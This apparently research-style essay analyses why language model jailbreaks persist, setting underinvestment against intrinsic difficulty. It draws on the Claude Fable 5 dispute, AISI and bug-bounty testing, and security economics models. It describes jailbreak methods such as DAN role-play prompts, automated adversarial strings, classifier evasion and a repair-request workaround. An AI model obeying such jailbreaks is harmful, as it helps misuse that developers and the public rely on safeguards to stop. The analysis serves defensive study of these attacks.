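# Underinvestment and intrinsic difficulty as explanations for persistent language model jailbreaks

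## What a jailbreak is and what it means for jailbreaks to persist

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent or code for stealing passwords. Users began getting around these refusals within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and have continued to do so. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had jailbroken every model it had tried to test.

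People disagree about why jailbreaks persist. One view is that developers tolerated them because chatbot misuse did little harm, and that serious spending would have stopped them. The other is that resisting a determined adversary is hard regardless of spending. Both views are hard to test until it is clear what has persisted, because people use "persist" to make several different claims, some much better supported than others.

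### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A developer first pretrains a model, adjusting billions of numerical weights until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a vast collection of web pages, books and code. The pretrained model has learned chemistry, programming and much else from this collection. It continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to decline anything. Developers then turn it into an assistant by showing it sample conversations and rewarding answers that people, or other models, rate highly. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a jailbreak needs only a wording for which the training fails to take effect.

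Because refusal training does not stop every harmful response, developers of the most capable systems have added safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that screen inputs, outputs or internal signals and block what looks harmful. Anthropic released one model with this design, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the testing of both, describes a two-stage defense. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second language model. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8,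 answers instead on most interfaces.

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones. The second mistake, called over-refusal, is the main drawback of stricter safeguards for users, and it was common with Fable 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, a range it calls the "safety margin", and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

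In the outermost layer, developers act on accounts rather than conversations. They restrict who may use a model, search their logs for patterns of misuse, and ban offenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company wanted jailbreaks to be either narrow or very expensive and counted on monitoring to catch the ones that succeeded, which is why it keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days. A test that records only whether the model gave a harmful answer ignores this layer, so it may overstate what a criminal could sustain for a month. All the outer layers depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Someone who can download the weights can remove the guardrails, as Davies noted, and the argument over persistence is mostly about models that nobody outside the company can download.

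### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a library runs a chatbot trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader who gets it to name the murderer in one book has jailbroken it. If the reader's trick works only for that book, it is a narrow jailbreak, a technique that unlocks one specific behavior and little else. If the same message gets the chatbot to spoil any novel, it is a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests in a subject. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because an attacker who finds one can reuse it for many requests.

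How wide the range must be is a matter of judgment, and testers set different standards. Davies uses the term for a recipe that consistently yields accurate, harmful information, enough to carry a user through a process that takes many exchanges with the model. Anthropic applies it, in cybersecurity, to a technique that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". A recipe that worked for only one long process might meet Davies's standard but not Anthropic's. A jailbreak can also be more than a single prompt. Anthropic's definition includes custom software that feeds requests to the model, and groups of AI agents that work on it together.

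### From role-play to automated search

The first jailbreaks to spread widely were role-play prompts. In December 2022, ChatGPT users began sharing a prompt that asked the chatbot to play "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character not bound by the rules. OpenAI adjusted the model, users rewrote the prompt, and successive versions of DAN circulated for months.

People had to devise new jailbreaks themselves until 2023, when researchers showed that a computer could generate them in large numbers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used a program to search for strings of text that jailbroke models with public weights. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. Three years later Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, was still wondering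 whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack, though he thought its work on classifiers looked relevant.

Since then, testers have found attacks on one new release after another. Davies's team found attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in the summer of 2025, and worked with the company on repairs. 0DIN, a program that pays researchers for jailbreaks, runs its whole catalog of known techniques against each new model as soon as it ships. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these techniques worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before finishing its run, though the unfinished run alone is unlikely to explain such a steep drop. Hall does not give the size of the catalog or the subjects on which the techniques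 worked, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in the results because it sells security testing.

### What it is that persists

Jailbreaks can persist even though any particular prompt usually stops working over time. Developers read the same forums as everyone else and can train against a prompt once they know of it. In June 2026, Anthropic learned of a technique that researchers at Amazon had used on Fable 5. Less than three weeks later, it announced a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But prompts stop working more slowly than the word "patched" suggests, since in Hall's figures 91 old prompts still worked on Opus 4.8.

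A family of techniques is harder to eliminate. It persists if an attacker can rework a blocked approach and get through again. This happened in the testing of Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, had found a way to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser while a close copy of Fable's safeguards was running. The firm had developed the approach against an earlier version of those safeguards and needed five days of work to adapt it to the launch version. The approach survived, but it matters more whether adapting it takes more work after each repair. The firm also spent about five days on another known method without finding a universal jailbreak.

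The strongest claim is that a working technique can always be found, whatever the developer does. Anthropic comes close to accepting this, writing that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. Testing alone cannot settle the question, because each new jailbreak confirms the claim for only one more model, and a failed search shows only that particular people with particular tools found nothing in the time they had. In practice, it is more useful to ask how much effort it takes to find a working technique.

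### Success rates, hours and dollars

The most common measure is the success rate. Testers give a model a fixed set of harmful requests, with or without known jailbreaks, and count the share that it answers. This rate is easy to measure and to compare between models, but it can be very misleading because a real attacker does not stop after a fixed number of tries. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after a hundred attempts and more than 99% after five hundred. Under this assumption, a developer could truthfully report a 1% success rate for a model that a persistent attacker would almost certainly break. Real attempts are not independent, however. Sending a blocked request again unchanged may never work, while an attacker who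 learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

A test that uses only published techniques can also miss a model's vulnerability to new ones, as two results on Fable 5 show. One outside partner tried harmful cyber requests with 30 public jailbreaks on the launch version, and the model complied with none of the requests. AISI's testers attacked the same version and within a few hours found a new jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks.

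Anthropic's automated test is closer to real conditions. An attacking model gets up to 400 turns per task, can break the task into pieces, and can rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards block it. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a sign of serious weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses.

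Expert hours measure how long a skilled team needs before anything works. Davies uses them throughout his talk and calls them "a pretty rough metric". The number depends heavily on who the experts are and what they already know. AISI asked readers not to treat its hours on Fable 5 as a measure of that model's relative robustness, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks in which the model acts through software tools. Hours added up across a crowd are an even rougher measure. In a public contest against Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. They found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. If that estimate is right, the average attempt took 36 seconds, so many of those hours may have been spent on quick retries. Participants also could not automate their attacks or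 rewind after a block, as a serious attacker would want to do.

Attacker cost here means the cost of finding a jailbreak that works. Measuring it in dollars puts hours, computing and skill on one scale. At an assumed 150 dollars an hour, a jailbreak that takes an expert forty hours costs 6,000 dollars to find, which is a lot for a prankster but very little for a criminal gang. Copying a published jailbreak costs almost nothing, so a high attacker cost protects the public only if the finder keeps the jailbreak secret or the developer fixes the flaw quickly.

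### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Davies said in his talk that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and can look very hard in company papers. Much of the gap arises because developers defend some subjects better than others. His team needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. A screenshot of a toxic answer and a system card reporting no universal jailbreak can both be accurate about that model.

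Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a company spokesperson denied that this was a jailbreak of Fable's safety systems. The spokesperson argued that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals is a familiar weakness of nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. By the spokesperson's account, a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. The security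 writer Bruce Schneier (2026) gave a brief opposing view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that Anthropic had meant the guardrails to prevent cyberattacks and that somebody had got around them within days.

If Fable 5 produced at least some of the answers in the screenshots, Pliny probably did jailbreak it in the ordinary sense, since it first refused and then answered. Anthropic's stricter test is the right one for judging catastrophic risk. Whether refusal training holds up without the classifiers is a separate question, and the spokesperson more or less conceded that it doesn't.

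The Amazon technique raised a different difficulty. It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. (Hall blamed Pliny's post for the government's decision to restrict access to the model that month, but Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #75*, both attribute it to Amazon's finding.) Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request, unpaid. In an interview with The Atlantic that Willison quoted, she said the model refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and called this "the model working as intended". Anthropic first described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak and later as a borderline case, a harmless task that its classifiers block only out of caution. Both descriptions can be right, because the technique got through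 a request that Anthropic had meant to block, but several weaker models gave the same kind of help. A wide safety margin makes such cases inevitable, and there are more of them to find when a developer blocks more harmless requests.

Anthropic has since tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Its draft, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, grades a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, does not count, although Pliny has treated this as a success. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new scores 0 regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used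 software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same output would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

That is a sensible way to decide which report to deal with first, but it is an awkward record of whether jailbreaks persist, since the number of severe ones can fall either because safeguards have improved or because other tools have caught up. The company whose product is under attack also has a stake in where the severity thresholds are set. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which does not rule out any number of less severe ones.

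## The two explanations and what each predicts

Both explanations for persistent jailbreaks are claims about how the effort a jailbreak takes changes with the developer's spending on safeguards. For one model and one subject, such as biology, this relationship is a curve with spending on the horizontal axis and attacker effort on the vertical axis. The over-refusal rate stays constant along the curve.

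The underinvestment explanation holds that the curve rises steeply and that developers have stayed near its start. Moderate spending would have put jailbreaks out of most attackers' reach, but developers had little reason to spend the money. Underinvestment could not explain why jailbreaks persist if developers had already climbed the curve or if spending more would not have helped.

The difficulty explanation has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, robustness barely rises with spending, so a developer who spends a hundred times more gets a model that is about as easy to break. In the weak form, spending improves robustness, perhaps by a lot, but no amount of it ends the problem. Attackers also erode the gain as they study each new defense, so robustness falls if the developer stops spending.

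Only the strong form of the intrinsic difficulty explanation contradicts underinvestment. A developer may have invested far too little and also face an endless contest with attackers. Davies seems to think both are true, since he credits the improvements he has measured to companies' effort and investment but thinks the field is still "a long way from cracking it" because attackers improve too.

"Companies do not care about jailbreaking", Van hamme wrote in *Jailbreaking*, an article for the security firm Blue41. He added that he could not entirely disagree with them, because a jailbroken chatbot gave people little that they could not find in a search engine or a textbook. A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, starts from the opposite premise, that AI companies have huge economic, regulatory and reputational incentives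 to solve jailbreaks. It argues that their failure to do so shows that training has not given the models the intended rule. One commenter on the post objected that defense can still be feasible when some inputs break a system. An encrypted file has such an input, the right key, but the file is protected because the key is hard to find.

### Attempts to measure the curve

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came close to plotting the curve for small models. They trained models mostly to sort text, for instance into spam and ordinary email, and then applied adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it on the results. For each amount of computing used in this defense, they measured how much an automated attack needed to reach a given success rate. When the defender doubled its computing, the attacker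 needed more computing to match its earlier success rate, but less than twice as much. If the attacker needed 40% more each time, for example, a defender who used sixteen times as much computing would force the attacker to use only about four times as much. The attacker kept this advantage at every model size they studied, though it shrank as the models grew.

In that setting, the curve rose, which counts against the strong form, but the defender could not keep up by matching the attacker's spending. Whether it needs to keep up depends on the attacker. Most people who want to misuse a chatbot have small budgets, and a defense works against them once a jailbreak costs more than it is worth to them. The models in the experiment were also far smaller than commercial ones, and their task was sorting email, which is very different from refusing to help with a weapon.

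Other work suggests that a model has no single curve. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computing an attacker has to use, reports that this amount differed by up to about five times between categories of harm within one model. It also rose and fell over the successive stages of safety training, so additional training sometimes made a model easier to attack. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars a budget-conscious attacker would pay to find a reusable universal jailbreak by working through a pool of candidates one at a time. On this measure, ten working jailbreaks count for less if they are minor variations on one technique than if they exploit ten independent weaknesses, a difference that would also matter to the developer who has to repair them.

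### Why over-refusal has to stay fixed

A system is easy to secure if nobody needs to use it. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is completely invulnerable and completely inaccessible. Similarly, a developer can make a model decline every message that touches on viruses. This leaves an attacker almost nothing to unlock, because a classifier can recognize a message's topic much more easily than its sender's purpose. But it also denies the model's help to nurses, students and vaccine researchers who ask about viruses.

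Because malicious users are rare, even a low error rate blocks many innocent conversations for each malicious one. Suppose that one biology conversation in 100,000 comes from somebody planning harm, and that a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will then block about a thousand innocent conversations for each malicious one it has any chance of stopping. A developer can make attacks harder in an afternoon, without learning anything new about defense, by setting the classifier to block more, as Anthropic did with the wide safety margin on Fable 5. It is more difficult to make attacks harder while keeping the model useful to people who ask similar questions for good reasons. An outsider can learn little about this tradeoff from a report that a new model resists attack better unless the report includes the over-refusal rate.

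Research on smaller models can build this condition into the measurement. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contains a case study of adversarial training on spam classifiers. A defense meets the study's target only if attacks succeed at most 10% of the time and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stays within two points of its starting value.

### Too little for whom, and on what

"Underinvestment" can mean that a developer spent less than its own interest called for, or that it spent what suited it but too little for everybody else. In the first case, the developer needs better information or better managers. In the second, it will change its behavior only if something changes what it stands to lose, such as a liability rule or a regulation.

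The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson made the classic case that security fails because of poor incentives. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he compared how banks handled fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson's conclusion was to expect trouble when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails.

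Much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on people who never chose to use the chatbot. If a scammer uses a jailbroken model to write letters to pensioners, the pensioners lose their savings and the developer loses, at most, some reputation. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) argued that private firms may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity for this kind of reason. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, presents a model in which firms spend too little because their clients cannot observe how much they spend. In that model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum or by shifting losses from clients to firms. Landymore complained in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that the companies don't care. He may have been right about their behavior, but that behavior may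 still serve their interests.

The effect of spending also depends on what it funds. Spending on deployment moves a developer along the existing curve by applying known defenses, through running classifiers, hiring testers and reading logs. Spending on research into defenses can raise the whole curve. A developer might buy every defense on the market while the industry neglects research, particularly since competitors can copy whatever a developer publishes. If a company suddenly spends heavily on deployment and gains little, the curve is probably flat at present, but ten years of well-funded research might have changed its shape. For both kinds of spending, the method can matter more than the amount. In the spam study in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models trained only against a weak attack made of random text never reached the target at any size.

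### How much a sensible developer would spend

Gordon and Loeb gave the standard account of how much a firm should spend on security, and their simplest case fits the question here well. Let *E* be the loss, in millions of dollars, that the developer expects from jailbreaks if it spends nothing. Let *z* be its spending, also in millions, and let *a* be the productivity of that spending. A high *a* corresponds to a steep curve, since spending that quickly makes attacks expensive also quickly reduces the number that succeed. After spending *z* the developer still expects to lose *E*/(*az* + 1), so it should choose the *z* that minimizes

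*E*/(*az* + 1) + *z*.

This total is smallest when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative, 1 − *aE*/(*az* + 1)², to zero gives

*z* = (√(*aE*) − 1)/*a*,

and if the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to spend nothing.

| Productivity *a* | Expected loss without spending *E* | Best spending *z* | Loss still expected |
|---|---|---|---|
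| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

Two of these developers spend nothing on defenses, for different reasons. One has effective defenses available, but with only a million at stake, it has too little to lose to justify using them. The other has a hundred million at stake, but its defenses are so ineffective that spending the first million on them would reduce its losses by slightly less than a million. The first developer fits the underinvestment explanation and the second fits the difficulty explanation, but an outsider who sees only that both ignore jailbreaks cannot tell them apart.

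The developer who does best in the table still expects to lose ten million. It could cut that to one million by spending 99 million instead of nine, but its total cost would then be 100 million, the same as with no defense. So a company that makes the right decision with good tools will leave some jailbreaks in place, and finding one is poor evidence that it was careless. A small budget doesn't prove neglect either, because in this version of the model the best spending never exceeds a quarter of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb found a limit of about 37% for two broader families of curves and left open whether it held generally. Willemson later built a counterexample in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, where the right amount is as much as 50%.

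The same arithmetic shows how a developer's private decision can be bad for the public. Suppose *a* = 1 and jailbreaks do 100 million dollars of harm in total, of which the developer bears one million. The developer then minimizes its own costs by spending nothing. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would spend nine million dollars and prevent 90 million dollars of harm.

Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that the firm makes one decision, that the threat stays the same whatever the firm does, and that enough spending can bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes. They excluded catastrophic losses, for which a firm would want to spend more than the expected loss alone justifies, so the example is a poor guide to how much anyone should spend on preventing a pandemic. They also noted that spending may not reduce some of the risk. If $60 million of the $100 million in expected harm comes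 from people who would switch to a model they can download and modify, the developer's spending can reduce only the other $40 million. With *a* = 1, the developer's best choice is then to spend about $5.3 million, which still leaves around $66 million in expected harm.

### Attackers who keep searching

A fixed threat is the least realistic of these assumptions, and Anderson had already explained why in the same paper where he blamed incentives. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, which is enough to find about one bug. Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours a year. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that Paddy's was among them. His own figures actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his point stronger. Brian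 has ten thousand times Paddy's resources but will probably miss the bug Paddy found. Since Paddy needs only one bug, Brian would have to find them all to be sure of stopping him.

Anderson described several conditions that would reduce the attacker's advantage. If only one bug in a hundred is dangerous, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers, although that is still far less effort than Brian needs. A single repair, such as a better compiler, might remove many bugs at once. Or engineers might make the critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. The case for safety classifiers rests mostly on the hope of a single repair, since a classifier that recognizes dangerous content in a model's answer should catch it however the attacker worded the question. If attackers need a universal jailbreak but find only narrow ones, their position is like Paddy's when most bugs are harmless.

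Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give conditions under which finding and fixing attacks is enough to eliminate them. They assume that there are *N* possible attacks, that testers have a probability of at least *ε* of discovering any unrepaired one in each round, that every repair works, and that no later update undoes it. The probability that any attack remains after *t* rounds is then at most *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*. With a million attacks and a 1% chance of discovery, about 1,850 rounds bring that probability below 1%, and ten times as many attacks would add only about 230 rounds. If these assumptions held for language models, sustained spending on testing and repair would eventually eliminate jailbreaks.

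The outcome changes when the number of possible attacks grows, for example because newer models accept longer conversations or use more tools. Developers still fix every attack eventually, but at any given moment some attack may remain unfixed. This is the weak form of the difficulty explanation, and even this result depends on assumptions that favor the developer. Testers may never think of some of the attacks that attackers do, and Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can disrupt a model's earlier safety training.

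They also have the defender first decide how much to spend on discovering attacks in advance and on repairing the damage afterward, and the attacker then decide how hard to search in response. Depending on the costs, the defender does best by funding both, only one, or neither. Faster repair can shorten the time a system stays compromised without making a compromise less likely. A developer who sensibly paid for quick repairs could therefore suffer as many successful jailbreaks as one who did nothing, and an outsider could not tell them apart by counting jailbreaks alone.

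### Telling the explanations apart

Before the stakes rise, nearly everything an outsider can observe fits both explanations. Developers spend little on defenses, new models are jailbroken soon after release, and old techniques return in altered form, whether more spending would improve robustness a lot or only a little. A rise in stakes while the technology stays the same would help tell the explanations apart, because developers would have a reason to spend more and outsiders could see how much robustness improved.

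Suppose, for example, that two developers each expect to lose $1 million from jailbreaks, the first with *a* = 1 and the second with *a* = 0.01. Neither spends anything on defenses. Their models then become more dangerous, and each now expects to lose $100 million. The first developer, whose defenses are more productive, spends $9 million and cuts its expected loss by 90%. The second still spends nothing. If a law or a public promise forces the second developer to spend $9 million too, its expected loss falls only to about $92 million.

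An outsider needs to know how much the developer spent and how the risk changed. In the table above, a developer with unproductive defenses and $10 billion at stake also cut its expected loss by 90%, but paid $900 million to do so. An outsider also has to measure directly how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, because the stakes may rise for attackers too. A model that can help with more valuable crimes attracts people who will search for longer, so harm can increase even as jailbreaks become harder to find.

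The closest thing to such a test came in 2025, when leading developers decided that their models were approaching capability thresholds for bioweapons, the levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies required stronger safeguards. But technology also changed as they responded, with researchers devising new classifiers and attackers gaining better tools. Comparing subjects within one model at one moment avoids some of this problem, because the company, the underlying model and the available techniques are the same, and mostly the stakes and the spending differ. However, subjects also differ in how easy it is to distinguish a harmful request from an ordinary one, so attacks could take more effort in some subjects than in others even if spending were equal.

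Comparisons between developers have a similar problem, since companies seldom publish what they spend on safeguards and their models and customers differ. Growth in capability is even harder to interpret. Davies recalled that people once hoped smarter models would understand the situation well enough to refuse. Howe and colleagues found no reliable gain in robustness from size alone. On one task, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, while on another, a model fifty times bigger was easier to attack. Larger models did learn more from each adversarial example, though each round of training took more computing. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that greater size strongly deters expensive automated attacks but offers little protection against cheap ready-made prompts. These results are consistent with capability helping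 defenders who also spend money, but none of the explanations offered makes it a substitute for spending.

Some jailbreaks may persist for reasons that neither explanation covers. In dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge serves both harmful and legitimate purposes, people may not agree on what the model should refuse. One example is the Amazon technique that got Fable 5 to find flaws in code by asking for repairs, since a competent assistant ought to repair insecure code. More spending cannot train a model to follow a rule that nobody has settled, so the failure rate would stay flat as spending rose even if the training worked perfectly.

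The model may also be the wrong place for the defense. Anderson pointed out that governments ended piracy through more than a century of treaties, naval actions and the overthrow of rogue governments, not by arming every merchant ship. Similarly, it might work better for developers to verify who their users are, or for society to control the materials that a weapon requires, than to try to make the model refuse every disguised request. Van hamme doubted the value of relying on filters alone because attackers take the easiest route and can already download capable models with the refusals removed. If this is right, the public can be well protected even if the curve for the model stays flat.

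The table sets out what each explanation predicts when over-refusal stays the same.

| Comparison | Underinvestment | Difficulty, strong form | Difficulty, weak form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes rise in a subject | Spending rises, and attacker cost rises steeply with it | Attacker cost barely moves, however much developers spend | Attacker cost rises, but testers still find jailbreaks and the gain shrinks without continued spending |
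| Across subjects in one model | Subjects with heavy spending are much harder to break than the rest | All subjects are about equally easy to break | Subjects with heavy spending are harder to break, though none is secure |
| Across developers | Attacker cost follows spending | Attacker cost is similar whatever each developer spends | Attacker cost follows recent spending, and every developer's model breaks eventually |
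| As models grow more capable | Attacker cost changes little unless spending rises too | Attacker cost stays low, and new abilities may open new routes | Defenses may become cheaper to train, while new abilities open new routes and attackers get better tools |

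## The case that developers tolerated jailbreaks because little was at stake

The underinvestment explanation for why jailbreaks persisted before 2025 rests on four claims: that jailbroken chatbots did little harm, that developers knew users could jailbreak their models and released them anyway, that better defenses were available, and that tolerating jailbreaks suited the companies. The evidence is strongest for the claim about what developers knew and weakest for the claim about defenses.

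### How much harm jailbroken chatbots did

A jailbreak does harm to the extent that it helps people do things they could not do as easily with a search engine and a textbook, and researchers call this extra help "uplift". Early uplift studies with human participants, including those by the policy institute RAND and by OpenAI in 2024, mostly tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological procedure or find information. Participants worked only with text, so the studies could not show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, where much depends on dexterity and practice.

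Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial of whether chatbots help novices do laboratory biology. They paid 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, to work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The five tasks together modeled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

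Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing human cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through the steps of most procedures. But the chatbots often supplied wrong DNA sequences, people who used them more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

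The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the result roughly measures how much a successful jailbreak would have helped a novice. Most were also newer than any model released in 2023 or 2024. If access to them helped this little, the earlier models on their own probably helped less.

However, so few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group to finish. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and they warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The result provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same models. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, although the funders had no authority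 over its design.

The earlier models could supply a criminal with facts, but they were too weak to do the work. In May 2024, AISI reported on five models already in public use. Most did about as well as human experts on more than 600 questions in chemistry and biology. On hacking exercises, the best models solved more than half of those meant for high school students but struggled with those meant for university students. None completed a task that would take a skilled programmer more than four hours.

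Fraud takes much less skill than making a virus. Testers hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could write convincing personalized messages for tricking a company's employees if the tester supplied background on the target. The *GPT-4 System Card* says this fell short of a ready-made upgrade to what fraudsters could already do. A fraudster may not need a jailbreak to get such messages, because a request for a polite email from the accounts department looks harmless. Neither the trial nor the AISI tests counted fraud victims, so "little harm" is a reasonable judgment about novices and biological weapons up to mid-2025 but little more than a guess about fraud. Developers were also guessing about biology when they released their models, because nobody had run a trial like this one.

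### What developers knew when they released their models

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it acknowledged in the system card that the model "can still be vulnerable" to jailbreaks, a line quoted in BetaNews' *The real risks of OpenAI's GPT-4*. OpenAI said it had reduced the range of jailbreaks that worked. It also wrote in the card that its preparations had reduced the risks without eliminating them, and it described the launch as a balance between minimizing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. Its product page listed adversarial prompts among the model's known limitations.

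AISI measured the remaining weakness in the same round of tests in May 2024. Its researchers wrote one simple attack for each of four models, tuned it on a small set of harmful questions, and then tried it on questions they had held back. They asked each question five times and counted the most compliant answer. Every model complied at least once with 90% to 100% of the questions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

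Counting the best of five tries makes a model look weaker than counting a single try. If the tries were independent, a 37% chance of success on each would produce 90% over five. That is still a terrible result for a defender, since a fifth try takes an attacker almost no effort. The researchers also applied the attacks to harmless questions on similar subjects and found that they did little damage to the quality of the answers. One model complied with up to 28% of the harmful questions without any attack. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings for its model, so by then the companies had heard about the problem from a government tester as well as from their own testers.

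It is therefore hard to dispute that developers knowingly released vulnerable models, but both explanations are consistent with this. They differ over whether developers passed up a defense that would have worked.

OpenAI's payments to outside researchers look at first like direct evidence that the company did not care about jailbreaks. In April 2023, it began offering $200 to $20,000 for reports of security flaws in its systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). SC Media counted 14 rewarded reports on the first day, with an average payment of $1,287.50. The program pays nothing for jailbreaks, and its rules give the DAN jailbreak as an example of what researchers should not submit.

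However, OpenAI's stated reason for not paying for jailbreak reports is that problems with a model's behavior "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. This is close to the difficulty explanation. It is convenient for the company, but it is also plausible, and rewards would have been very expensive because jailbreaks were so easy to produce. Researchers could still report them through a separate form, without payment.

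In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second program for safety problems and again excluded jailbreaks, giving as examples a model using rude language or returning information that is easy to find with a search engine. The program does pay for reliable prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, turn it against its user. OpenAI also runs occasional private contests on jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons. It therefore pays for failures that could do serious damage but not for those that usually do little harm, as one would expect if underinvestment explains why jailbreaks persist.

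### Which defenses were available

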